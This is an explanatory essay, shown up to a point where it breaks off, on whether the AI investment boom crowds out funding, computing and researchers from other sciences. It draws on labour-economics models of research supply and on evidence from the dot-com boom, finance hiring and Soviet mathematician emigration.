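# Does the AI investment boom crowd out other scientific research and talent?

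## What does it mean for AI to crowd out other science, and how would we know?

The AI investment boom is the rapid rise in spending on data centres, chips and AI development since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A handful of American technology companies supply most of the money. AI development uses many of the same resources as other sciences, including fast computers, private capital, public grants and people with doctorates. Some researchers and economists therefore worry that the boom leaves less for fields such as biology and physics, an effect economists call crowding out.

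Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, meaning buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculated that total from the companies' own guidance. That total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a larger figure, as much as $828 billion, because it includes SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

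Public science budgets are far smaller. The American figures below are the sums Congress provided for fiscal 2026, as listed in Agarwal's *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills*. The British figure comes from DSIT (2026), the UK's science ministry, and the European one from BayFOR's *EU agrees on 2026 annual budget* (2025).

| Spender | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (capital expenditure) | 2026 | $720–740 billion |
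| US National Institutes of Health (biomedicine) | fiscal 2026 | $47.2 billion |
| US National Science Foundation (most other basic research) | fiscal 2026 | $8.75 billion |
| US Department of Energy, Office of Science | fiscal 2026 | $8.4 billion |
| NASA science programmes | fiscal 2026 | $7.25 billion |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main British funder) | 2026–27 | £9.25 billion |
| Horizon Europe (the EU research programme) | 2026 | €13 billion |

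The four American budgets total $71.6 billion, about a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend. In the third quarter of 2026, the companies spent over $210 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. At that pace, they spend as much as the National Science Foundation's annual budget about every four days.

These are different things, though. Capital expenditure is mostly not research, much of the equipment it buys serves paying customers, and not all of it goes to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment at about $600 billion this year, or about 2% of US GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics on research, says in *What gets measured gets managed* that headline figures of this kind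 often lack transparency, consistency and independent verification.

For other sciences, the amount spent on AI matters less than what the money buys. Meta's spending on gravel takes very little from a cell biologist, but spending the same amount to hire a physicist whom a university also wanted might take a good deal from physics.

### Crowding out, crowding in and the counterfactual

Crowding out occurs when growth in one activity makes another smaller than it would otherwise have been, and crowding in occurs when it makes the other larger. AI could do either to a scientific field. AI companies could hire away the field's statisticians, or AI tools could make those statisticians' work more valuable to funders. If both happen at once, the net effect matters.

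In both definitions, "would otherwise have been" refers to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the boom. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim of crowding out includes an estimate of it, whether stated or not.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that an opportunity cost does not prove that AI crowds out more valuable projects. Every investment has an opportunity cost, because the capital, land and engineers that go into a data centre could have gone somewhere else. To show crowding out, we need to know where they would have gone. If Alphabet had built fewer data centres this year, it might have bought back its own shares or left the money in the bank, neither of which would have funded malaria research. The Goldman economists, who studied the whole US economy and not science in particular, concluded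 that crowding out exists but that common accounts exaggerate it.

A second confusion is between a field's share of a total and its level, which is the absolute amount. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on research, including $20 million on oceanography. Ten years later, after an AI boom, it spends $300 million, including $30 million on oceanography. Oceanography's share has fallen from 20% to 10%, even though its funding has grown by half. One newspaper could correctly report that oceanography is losing ground to AI, and another that it has record funding.

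Neither newspaper would have shown whether AI crowded oceanography out, because the visible budget figures, $20 million and $30 million, are the same either way. If the field would have received $36 million without the boom, then the boom cost it $6 million, even though its budget rose. If it would have received only $25 million, then the boom crowded in $5 million, perhaps because AI tools made ocean data more useful and the government decided to collect more of it.

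Real budgets show the same pattern as the invented one. UKRI's budget rises by 4.6% in 2026–27, which is above inflation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025). The four companies' capital expenditure rose by 84% in the year to the third quarter. UKRI's share of the combined total is therefore falling sharply, even though British researchers have more money than before. In the US, by Agarwal's percentages, the four research budgets together grew by well under 1% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, so they fell slightly after inflation, but these figures give no reason to attribute that fall to AI.

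### Three tests

Nobody can observe how other science would have fared without the AI boom, so the practical approach is to look for the evidence that crowding out should leave. Three questions can guide most of that search, and they apply to people, computing, private capital and public grants.

**Has the amount reaching other fields fallen?** The right measure is the absolute amount a field receives, counted in researchers, processor hours or inflation-adjusted dollars. A field can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as finishing a telescope or answering its main question. It can also grow and still receive less than it would have without the AI boom, as when oceanography gets $30 million instead of $36 million. Still, large losses are unlikely in a field that has kept to its earlier trend throughout the boom, and a drop well below that trend needs an explanation.

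Price changes can help show whether AI is crowding out another field. If AI companies compete with biologists for the same people or chips, prices rise for everyone and biologists buy less. If biology departments hire fewer people because their own budgets have shrunk, there is no reason for pay to rise. So a drop in hiring or purchases suggests a new rival buyer or reduced supply if pay or prices are rising, and a problem within the field if they are flat.

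Each resource has a different kind of price. For people it is pay, for computing it is the rental cost of a processor hour, and for investment in a young company it is the return that investors demand. Public grants have no ordinary price, and the nearest equivalent is an applicant's chance of success. When an institution provides a resource for free, as many national supercomputing centres do, scarcity leads to longer queues or smaller allocations.

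**Do timing and comparison groups point to AI rather than another cause?** Timing can rule out some explanations. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so most of the increase has come in the past two years. A decline that began in 2021 must have had another cause, at least at first, and any effect of AI spending should be stronger in 2026 than in 2024. Effects that work through training are an exception because they take years to appear. A student who chose computer science over chemistry in 2023 because of ChatGPT may not finish a doctorate until around 2030, so the number of new chemistry doctorates won't show that loss until then.

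Comparison groups can help separate AI's effect from other causes when timing alone can't. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026 the proportion of new doctorates who stay in their field falls by 12 percentage points in physics and 5 in geology, and that AI companies recruit many physicists but hardly any geologists. Causes that affected both groups, such as a bad academic job market, would explain roughly 5 points of the fall in physics. The other 7 may be due to AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both proportions would have changed by the same amount without the boom, which is often debatable, and that AI didn't affect the geologists. If geologists were also retraining as machine-learning engineers, 7 points would underestimate AI's effect on physics.

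### AI-building and AI-using research

All of this assumes that we can tell AI apart from the other sciences, which has become harder. Much of the disagreement about crowding out arises because people draw the line between them in different places.

AI-building research is about AI itself, such as a new method of training language models or a theory of why neural networks work. AI-using research applies AI as a tool in another field, as when a biologist predicts a protein's shape with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Chemistry loses a researcher when a chemist leaves to train language models, but a chemist who starts screening molecules with a neural network stays in the field and may become more productive. *AI in Science* models AI as a research tool for searching very large numbers of combinations. It concludes that AI raises scientific productivity, though with different returns in data-rich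 biology and in physics, where anomalies are sparse.

Some research contributes to both AI and another science. When a physicist invents a new kind of neural network to analyze data from a particle detector, any rule that counts the work in only one field is arbitrary.

The distinction also matters for the best-known version of the worry, the "brain drain" from universities to AI companies. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on Schneier on Security first published in *Nature* in 2026, cites a sharp rise in the number of university AI and machine-learning researchers moving to industry. These researchers were already building AI, and most presumably continue to do so after they move. Universities lose teachers and independent critics, which may be serious, but the moves don't directly take anyone from biology or physics.

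*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which draws on the open publication database OpenAlex, found that the use of AI in research grew exponentially after 2015 in every field except mathematics and energy. Anyone who counts every paper that uses AI as AI research will conclude that AI is taking over science.

Funding data can also make a change of method look like a shift of money between fields. Suppose a malaria laboratory has a grant of €500,000, and its technicians count parasites on microscope slides by eye. Some years later, the laboratory wins the same sum to study the same question, but it now spends €20,000 on an off-the-shelf image classifier to analyse the slides and mentions machine learning in the abstract. A funder that sorts grants by keyword would record €500,000 moving from biology to AI, even though the whole grant, including the €20,000 for software, still paid for malaria research.

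Researchers usually track AI research funding by counting keywords, for lack of a better method. According to the OECD, there is no comprehensive way to track and compare this funding across countries and agencies. Its working paper *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* uses a list of key terms to identify "AI-related" projects in 13 funding databases from eight member countries and the EU. This is a sensible way to find projects that involve AI, but it is poorly suited to finding projects that other fields have lost.

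Grant proposals may also contain more AI terms over time simply because AI concepts have become common in science, a possibility that *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal research funding, allows for. Applicants who believe that a funder favours AI may also have a reason to add such terms. One person interviewed for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of start-ups, called AI "the sexy thing for investors" and thought that many products sold as AI were not AI at all. That remark is old and about companies, not laboratories, but these applicants face much the same temptation.

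Counting words can also miss some AI work. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched US federal grant announcements for AI terms and found 633 to review by hand. A mention of AI in an announcement did not necessarily lead to anyone developing or using it. But the announcements also mentioned AI in ways that the official grant summaries and spending records left out, so those records understate how much AI the government pays for. Because the errors run in both directions, subtracting a fixed percentage from the total would not correct them.

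A better approach is to classify research by what it uses AI for. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, took proposals submitted to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones, and used keywords and a language model to record whether each involved AI, what type, and in what role. They then linked these records to detailed budgets. With data like this, the malaria grant can still be counted as biology.

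### Rival explanations

Even if a field has shrunk in absolute terms, not only in share, and no work has been relabelled, four causes other than crowding out by AI could have produced the same decline in the same years.

Central banks raised interest rates steeply from 2022, which hurts companies whose profits are a decade away, including most young biotechnology companies. Governments have cut public science budgets or threatened to. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, for fiscal 2027, House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to the National Science Foundation and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases. Stricter immigration rules reduce the supply of foreign students and postdoctoral researchers. Funding for vaccines, diagnostics and biotechnology surged during the pandemic, so a chart of that funding that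 starts in 2021 will slope downwards whatever AI companies do.

Some of these causes are hard to separate from AI. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, although the Goldman economists put that effect at only 0.05 percentage points so far. Immigration rules that reduce the number of foreign researchers lead to higher pay and fewer hires, as would competition from a rich rival employer, so the comparison groups are needed to distinguish the two because the price test cannot.

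AI hiring and cuts to research funding can affect the same scientist. The *Nature* essay describes AI companies offering enormous salaries at a time when American universities "suffer massive losses of federal funding". A professor who leaves for an AI company in 2026 may be leaving because of the salary or because the grant that paid for the laboratory has ended, and a count of departures doesn't show which.

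## When does a boom in one field shrink the others?

When an AI company hires a physicist, physics loses one, at least for a while. But the field may eventually shrink by fewer physicists than AI companies hire, because higher pay may keep more students in science or bring researchers from abroad, and some of them may fill the empty posts. Economists studied this problem long before the AI boom, mostly because governments wanted to know whether subsidies for research and development (R&D) lead to more research or only raise researchers' pay.

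### A fixed pool of researchers

In the simplest case, the number of researchers is fixed. The growth economist Romer (2001) notes in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that if researchers are the only input, spending on research equals their number multiplied by their average pay. Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers and spends $10 billion a year on them, or $100,000 each. If spending rises to $12 billion and nobody new can join, average pay rises to $120,000 and the country gets no more research. Any one employer can still expand by outbidding the others, but they cannot all expand at once.

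David and Hall (2000) present a simple model of this in *Heart of Darkness*. A public agency with a set budget and private companies share a fixed pool of researchers, and the companies hire until the last researcher is worth exactly their salary. When the agency's budget grows, pay rises and the companies employ fewer people. The same logic applies in reverse when AI companies want more researchers. If pay rises by 10%, a public laboratory with $10 million for salaries can employ about 91 people instead of 100.

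The model also shows why spending is a poor measure of crowding out. Companies that lose researchers may spend more on research than before because their remaining staff cost more, which would look like crowding in when measured by R&D expenditure.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American pay data that federal research spending raises scientists' pay significantly, particularly in occupations close to defence. During the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a fraction of GDP. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that, because so much of the money went into pay, the usual estimates overstate how well R&D policy works, perhaps by 30 to 50%. Companies without federal contracts had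 to match the higher pay, so public money crowded out some private invention.

The AI boom is mostly private, but a rich new employer affects physicists' pay in much the same way whether it is a company or a government. How the money is spent matters more than who spends it. Salaries make up most ordinary R&D spending, whereas AI companies spend enormous sums on chips and buildings. A billion dollars of AI investment therefore pushes up researchers' pay less than a billion dollars of defence research did in the 1980s.

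### Letting the pool grow

Now suppose that higher pay attracts new researchers. How many of the people AI gains then come from other fields?

Let L be the total number of researchers and s the share who work outside AI. When AI companies start hiring, everyone's pay rises by a small fraction x. If other fields employ η% fewer researchers for every 1% rise in pay, they lose sηxL researchers. The higher pay also draws εxL more people into research, where ε is the supply elasticity, the percentage change in the number of researchers when their pay rises by 1%.

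AI employs everyone whom the other fields don't, so it gains both groups, or (sη + ε)xL people. Dividing the other fields' loss by AI's gain cancels x and L and leaves the diversion ratio, the part of AI's gain that comes out of other fields and not from new entrants:

D = sη / (sη + ε)

Suppose 70,000 of 100,000 researchers work outside AI, so that s = 0.7. If η is 0.5 and pay rises by 10%, other fields cut their staff by 5%, or 3,500 people. The table shows what happens for different supply elasticities.

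| Supply elasticity (ε) | New entrants | AI's gain | Diversion ratio (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 8,500 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 13,500 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 23,500 | 0.15 |

Other fields lose 3,500 people in every row because every row assumes the same 10% rise in pay. A boom of a given size would raise pay more where the supply of researchers responds less to pay. For AI companies to hire 8,500 more researchers, pay would have to rise by 10% if ε is 0.5. If the pool of researchers is fixed, pay would have to rise by roughly 24%, and other fields would lose all 8,500.

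A diversion ratio close to one does occur, at least between places. Many American states offer tax credits to companies that do research there. Using data from 1981 to 2004, Wilson found in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* that these credits raise research within the state, but that nearly all of the increase comes from other states. Wilson's result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because it is harder for a chemist to change fields than to move from Ohio to California.

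D includes only losses to other research fields, so it leaves out, for example, the loss to medicine when a new entrant would otherwise have become a doctor.

### When pay differs between employers

The formula assumes one common wage, so when AI companies pay more, every other employer of researchers has to pay more too. That approximation is reasonable for people with similar skills but bad for science as a whole. In the 1980s, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about Goolsbee's work, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers didn't share in the pay rises because their work had little to do with defence. AI companies probably compete hard for statisticians and physicists but very little for field botanists. The formula makes more sense when applied only to fields that share a labour market with AI, with s as their share of that smaller group.

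University funding often comes from grants that do not grow when market pay rises. The effect on hiring depends on which part of the grant is fixed. If the total is fixed but the university can choose what to pay, a 1% rise in pay means it employs about 1% fewer people, as in David and Hall's public agency. Then η is 1, and with s at 0.7 and ε at 0.5, the diversion ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.58.

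If a grant fixes the salary, universities and AI companies no longer pay a common wage. Suppose a grant pays for ten postdoctoral researchers at $65,000 each. The university still wants ten people however much AI companies pay, so η is zero and the formula gives a diversion ratio of zero. That is clearly wrong, because some of the ten will leave and the university can't offer enough to replace them. The loss depends on how willing the researchers are to leave, not on how many the university wants to hire. If a 1% rise in AI pay causes φ per cent of them to leave, φ replaces η in the formula. With s and ε as before, D is about 0.22 when φ is 0.2 and 0.58 when φ is 1.

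Some evidence suggests φ is fairly low. Romer cites work by Scott Stern showing that people with doctorates accept substantially lower pay to keep doing science. However, they may still leave if offered five times their salary.

Fixed salaries also make pay a weaker test for crowding out. When a grant or pay scale sets salaries, they stay flat even if AI companies are hiring half of a department's staff, so unfilled posts are better evidence.

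### How strongly does supply respond?

Much therefore depends on ε, and there is no single good estimate of it. It is lower over one year than over twenty, because a doctorate takes years to complete.

David and Hall argue that immigration is the main source of extra researchers in the short run. Romer's figures fit that view. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000 for US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners. A country's supply elasticity of researchers therefore depends partly on its visa policy. If a government restricts the entry of foreign scientists during an AI boom, a larger share of AI's new staff will come from the country's own laboratories.

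Romer blames the universities for American students' weak response. Among white students entering college, 12% intended to major in natural sciences and 9% in engineering, but only 8% and 5% of graduates took those degrees. Grading was also harsher in science courses: at 21 selective universities, 54% of students in the mathematics courses he compared got an A or a B, against 85% in English. Students also knew little about pay. When Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for application materials, none provided the distribution of graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did so at the first request. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science showed no strong trend, even as the personal computer and the internet spread.

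Romer concluded that American policy had been subsidising demand for scientists when it should have subsidised supply. Tax credits and research grants for companies increase demand, and if supply barely responds, much of the money goes into higher pay for scientists. He suggested spending $2–2.5 billion a year on supply, for example by rewarding colleges that produce more science graduates and offering promising students portable fellowships of $20,000 a year. His argument seems stronger in an AI boom, when companies need no help in raising demand. In the example above, a policy that raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the diversion ratio from 0.78 to 0.41.

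*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) followed American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 and estimated the market value of patents from share prices. When the average value of patents in a research field rises by 1%, only 0.14% more inventors apply for patents in it. The response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards, which may reflect increasing specialisation. Over ten-year periods, the response is somewhat larger, between 0.12% and 0.3%.

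The 0.14 estimate can't be used as ε because it covers movement into one field from anywhere, including other fields, whereas ε measures growth in the whole pool. The estimate also uses the value of patents as a stand-in for researchers' rewards. If pay rises by less than patent values do, researchers respond more strongly to pay than 0.14 implies. The estimate still suggests that people change fields slowly, so a boom may raise pay well before it draws many researchers out of other fields.

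Students are more flexible. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compare their result with a survey of undergraduates in which a 1% rise in an occupation's expected earnings made students 0.74% more likely to choose it. If every new generation of researchers responded that strongly, and about 3% of researchers retired and were replaced each year, only 15% of the pool would have turned over after five years, so ε would be about 0.11 and D about 0.76. Once the whole pool had turned over, D would be about 0.32. Both values of D are probably too low, since some of the students drawn to the booming field would otherwise have chosen another science.

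A boom can also leave other employers better off once it ends. David and Hall point out that people who trained expecting high salaries keep their skills when those salaries disappear. Other employers can then hire them, perhaps for less than before.

### Why researchers crowd into the same field

The diversion ratio describes what happens after AI companies decide to hire. It doesn't show why so much research effort goes into one area or whether that amount is right.

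The usual starting point is directed technical change, the theory that profit influences what people invent. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two forces that determine how profitable a technology is, market size and price. Market size matters because an improvement worth $10 a year to each user can earn up to $10 million a year with a million users and $10 billion with a billion, and it may cost the same to develop. Price matters because scarce goods are expensive, which makes it profitable to invent better ways to produce them. Which force is stronger depends on how easily one good can replace another. If substitution is easy, scarcity raises prices only a little, and invention goes to the bigger market.

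The theory's key assumption is that inventors follow profit, which seems about right for AI companies. A language model can serve lawyers, programmers and schools at once, which gives it an unusually large market. Under the theory, if researchers abandoned antibiotics and the drugs ran short, prices would rise and some researchers would return. This correction works only in fields that produce something to sell. Cosmology doesn't, so no price rises when cosmologists become scarce, and any correction has to come from their funders.

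Profit-seeking can also send too many people to the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that this happens even if inventors receive the full social value of what they invent. The simplest version of their model has two researchers and two problems, say a "hot" one worth $10 million and another worth $6 million. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving whichever problem they choose. Two working on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it between them, and each is equally likely to get the reward.

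If both researchers choose the hot problem, each can expect $3.75 million. Switching to the other problem would bring an expected $3 million, so neither switches. Together they produce an expected $7.5 million, but splitting up would produce $8 million. The second researcher on the hot problem adds only $2.5 million to the expected total but can expect to receive $3.75 million. The other $1.25 million comes out of the first researcher's expected reward.

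If m researchers work on a problem worth z, and P(m) is the probability that they solve it, each expects P(m)z/m. Researchers switch problems until this average is equal across all the problems that anyone works on. But total value is highest when the contribution of the last person to join, P′(m)z, is equal across them. Under the standard assumptions about research races, the gap between the average and the last person's contribution grows as a problem gets more crowded, so too many people work on hot problems and too few on the rest.

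Time makes the distortion worse. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so there is less reason to hurry than each competitor thinks. Competitors ignore this because someone else may have solved it by then. When one competitor does solve it, the others must also switch to different problems, a burden the winner doesn't bear.

Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that when researchers cannot move to new problems, the best allocation yields at most about 20% more than the market does. When researchers can move at a cost and new problems keep arriving, a rough calculation gives a far bigger loss, with the market achieving only 28% of the attainable value. I would not put much weight on the 28% figure. In a related version of the model where moving costs nothing, the market gets the allocation exactly right, so the size of the loss depends heavily on details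 that nobody has measured for AI.

The model's central assumption is that nobody owns a problem until they have solved it. That fits AI well, since several companies are trying to build similar AI systems at once and none can reserve the task for itself. Other assumptions fit less well. The number of researchers is fixed, which is roughly true for a year or two but not for twenty. Solving one problem in the model doesn't open up better ones, whereas AI researchers constantly build on each other's results. Hopenhayn and Squintani accept that this would reduce the loss. The model also assumes that the cost of moving is the same for everyone, which ignores the pivot penalty, the loss of impact that researchers suffer when they leave their earlier subject.

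If the model is broadly right, a tax credit for all research won't help, because the same competitors will still choose which problems to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani favour support for less profitable areas, like the existing subsidies for rare disease drugs. They add that prizes and academic careers can make crowding worse if they reward only a few high-profile breakthroughs.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, describe two other ways for companies to choose projects badly. One is racing to finish easy projects before a rival does, while leaving harder and more valuable ones for later because they will probably still be available. An AI company might chase a small improvement that its competitors are about to release and put off more valuable work.

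A company may also choose projects by how much of their value it can keep. Suppose one invention is worth $100 million to society and its inventor can capture 5% of that, while another is worth $20 million and its inventor can capture half. The company would earn $5 million from the first and $10 million from the second, so it picks the second. This could pull research towards AI products, which companies can sell by subscription, and away from findings that anyone can use for free.

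Patents and prizes don't reliably solve either problem. The right reward for an invention depends on what researchers could have discovered instead, and nobody can observe the value of inventions that don't exist. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may even leave society worse off than no policy.

As Hopenhayn and Squintani note, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects for free and never duplicate each other's work. Under those assumptions, it is efficient for everyone to work on the most valuable project and then move together to the next. Neither assumption fits a chemist considering a move into AI. The first is more plausible for a machine-learning engineer choosing between two AI projects, so the model probably explains choices within AI better than moves into it.

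### When is a shift a loss?

A shift towards AI is not bad in itself. If AI research has become more valuable, some researchers ought to move into it, and high pay is one way for them to learn where they are most useful. On this view, a shift is a loss only where private and social returns differ, so that the gain to the researcher and employer is a poor guide to the gain to everyone.

Salaries alone don't show whether society gains when an AI company hires a scientist from another field. Suppose a biologist produces $400,000 of value a year, of which her employer captures $150,000. An AI company that could capture $300,000 from work worth $600,000 would outbid her employer, and society would gain $200,000 a year from her move. If her biology were worth $900,000 because other laboratories build on it, but her employer still captured only $150,000, the same offer would still draw her away,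 and society would lose $300,000 a year.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result fits this rule. In their model, the second researcher on a hot problem receives more than she adds, so the private return to joining exceeds the social return, even though an invention is worth the same to its inventor as to society.

On average, research is worth much more to society than to those who pay for it. Romer cites a survey by Zvi Griliches in which estimates of the social return cluster between 20% and 60% a year, and Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that social returns are twice private ones. That is a good reason to welcome a boom that brings new people into research. Whether researchers should move from biology to AI depends on how the gap between private and social returns differs between the two fields.

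Defensive hiring, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call it, is one reason to suspect that AI's private returns are too high. An established company may hire researchers partly to push up pay and make it too expensive for a new rival to start. Such a company will pay a researcher more than her work is worth. In their model of the US economy, this practice reduces productivity growth, even though the higher pay also attracts people into research. They didn't study AI companies separately, but defensive hiring seems likely in a market where a few rich companies compete for scarce specialists.

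There are also reasons to expect the opposite. AI companies don't capture all the value of their work. Users may gain more than they pay, rivals learn from published results, and AI tools may help other sciences. David and Hall asked whether crowding out is necessarily bad and found that economists had much more theory than evidence for wasteful private research. The available evidence suggested that competitors' projects usually help each other enough to offset the harm.

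Even if AI research has the higher social return on average, where the next researcher should go depends on how much one more person would add to each field. The third person in the country to work on a neglected crop disease may add far more than the ten-thousandth person to work on language models.

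## What did earlier booms do to other research?

The closest precedent for the AI boom is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Investors put large sums into information and communication technology (ICT), then withdrew much of their money after share prices collapsed in 2000. Enough time has passed to see what happened to the people who went to work in ICT, and whether they were useful to other employers afterwards.

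### The dot-com boom

*Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) tracks French workers through payroll records from 1994 to 2015. Its "skilled workers" are managers and professionals in private companies, so it isn't a study of scientists. But 70% of the skilled workers in ICT had technical jobs, twice the proportion in the overall economy, and AI companies hire similar people.

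In 1996, 17.5% of skilled people starting their first job went into ICT. That share rose to 31% by 1999 and fell back to 19% by 2004. People who had already worked for five years or more barely contributed to the shift, as the theory predicts.

Other sectors' share of new skilled workers therefore fell from 82.5% to 69%, or by about a sixth. The number of people they hired may not have fallen, since they would have hired as many as before if the total intake grew by a fifth in those three years. ICT's share of all skilled workers rose much less than its share of new ones, from 12.5% in 1996 to 16.5% in 2001, and part of that rise continued an older trend. The rest of the economy's share fell from 87.5% before the boom to 83.5% at the peak, a decline of less than 5%.

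The people who joined ICT during the boom initially earned 5% more than similar people in other sectors, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over their first fifteen working years, they earned about €18,000 less in total.

The boom may have attracted weaker workers, or ICT companies may have needed fewer people after the crash. Hombert and Matray tested both explanations by looking at people who entered ICT just before and just after the boom.

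| Started work in ICT | Starting pay, compared with other sectors | Pay in 2015, compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 (before the boom) | Similar or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001 (during the boom) | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–05 (after the crash) | Slightly lower | No lower |

The 1994–96 entrants fell behind by the same amount, even though they chose ICT before anyone expected a boom, so the boom can't have drawn weaker people into that group. The 2003–05 entrants joined the same industry after the crash and soon caught up with workers in other sectors, so weak demand doesn't explain the gap either. Job losses in the crash explain almost none of it. Hombert and Matray conclude that the skills people learned during the boom went out of date. The gap appears only among people in technical jobs, not among managers, and it is wider for those who started at more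 technical companies.

Fast technological change could have both attracted the money and made those skills obsolete, so the boom itself may not have been the cause. But investors seem to have made the problem worse. According to the newest version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), funding went disproportionately to the companies whose workers' productivity later fell most.

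This weakens David and Hall's point about the people a boom leaves behind. Other employers can still hire these people after the boom, but what they learned may be worth less by then.

Swedish evidence is more encouraging. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) compares IT graduates with graduates in other subjects who went to the same school and college and had similar school grades. About 60% of the IT specialists who graduated in 2000 worked in the IT sector, against about 20% of those who graduated in 2003. Relative to graduates in other subjects, IT graduates of the bust years initially earned about 24% less than those of the boom years, but ten years later the gap was about 6%.

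Most of that recovery took place outside IT. A decade later, the graduates of the bust years were still 15 percentage points less likely to work in the sector, and many had moved into well-paid occupations largely unrelated to IT. IT specialists who had started work before the boom mostly stayed in the industry but moved towards lower-paying companies.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hombert and Matray followed people who spent the boom working in ICT, whereas many of Liu's bust-year graduates never got jobs there. If AI follows the same pattern, other fields will fairly easily absorb a young physicist who fails to get a job at an AI company, but one who spends five years at such a company may return with fewer skills that another field can use.

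### Finance and the engineers

Before AI, the usual complaint was that banks drew talent away from science. Marin and Vona (2022) report that roughly a fifth of new physics graduates take jobs in finance, more than go into high-tech industries. *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?* (Shu, 2016) reports that before the 2008 crisis, finance took between 20% and 30% of the graduates who went straight into work from universities such as MIT and Harvard.

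Those numbers don't show that the growth of finance caused the moves, because some physicists would have become bankers anyway. Gupta and Hacamo's *Early Career Choices of Superstar Entrepreneurs* (2019) addresses this by comparing elite American engineers from the same university, subject and year who faced different local job markets. According to the abstract on ExpertFile, talented engineers were more likely to leave engineering for finance where finance was growing fast. A later version compares engineers from the same course who graduated one year apart, according to *Brain Drain* (2022) in Plausibly Exogenous, a newsletter about research designs.

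Engineers drawn into finance by the boom also became less likely to start companies later, according to Hombert and Matray's summary of the findings.

Shu found that finance mostly doesn't take the people who would have invented the most. The study matched MIT graduates to patent records. Among those with science and engineering degrees, a grade average one standard deviation higher was associated with a 28% greater chance of becoming an inventor, 40% more patents, and a 44% lower chance of entering finance. Graduates with higher grades were less likely to enter trading and quantitative analysis as well as investment banking. Shu's explanation is that invention rewards deep knowledge of one subject, whereas finance rewards general analytical ability and social skills.

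About 88 in every 1,000 science and engineering graduates of 2006–08 went straight into finance, and about 134 in every 1,000 such graduates from 1994–2008 went on to hold a patent. If the 88 had had an average chance of inventing something, finance would have drawn away at most about 12 inventors per 1,000 graduates. The graduates who chose finance had weaker grades, which suggests the loss was smaller. But patent counts leave out most of what a mathematician or an astronomer produces.

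Shu's second test was the financial crisis, which suddenly removed many finance jobs. MIT students who were in their first year at the time became more likely to choose science or engineering and less likely to choose management or economics. The shift involved only 3–4% of the class, and those students had arrived with below-average academic records. Shu found no change among students already in their second or third year. Of the graduates who began their careers in science or engineering, nearly 90% were still in those fields at least six years later, and under 5% had moved to finance.

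Both studies can be right, because finance can draw in engineers who would otherwise have built companies without drawing in most of the best inventors. But Shu's result gives little reason to expect the same of AI. Banks left the strongest science students alone partly because they had no special use for deep scientific knowledge. AI companies need people who can do original research, so they probably want the students who were least interested in banking.

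### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Most established scientists stay in science, but they can change subject within it. A natural experiment in mathematics gives some idea of when they do.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had been isolated for decades and was strong in some areas, such as differential equations, and much less active in others, such as statistics, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new competitors while others had hardly any. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared the two groups.

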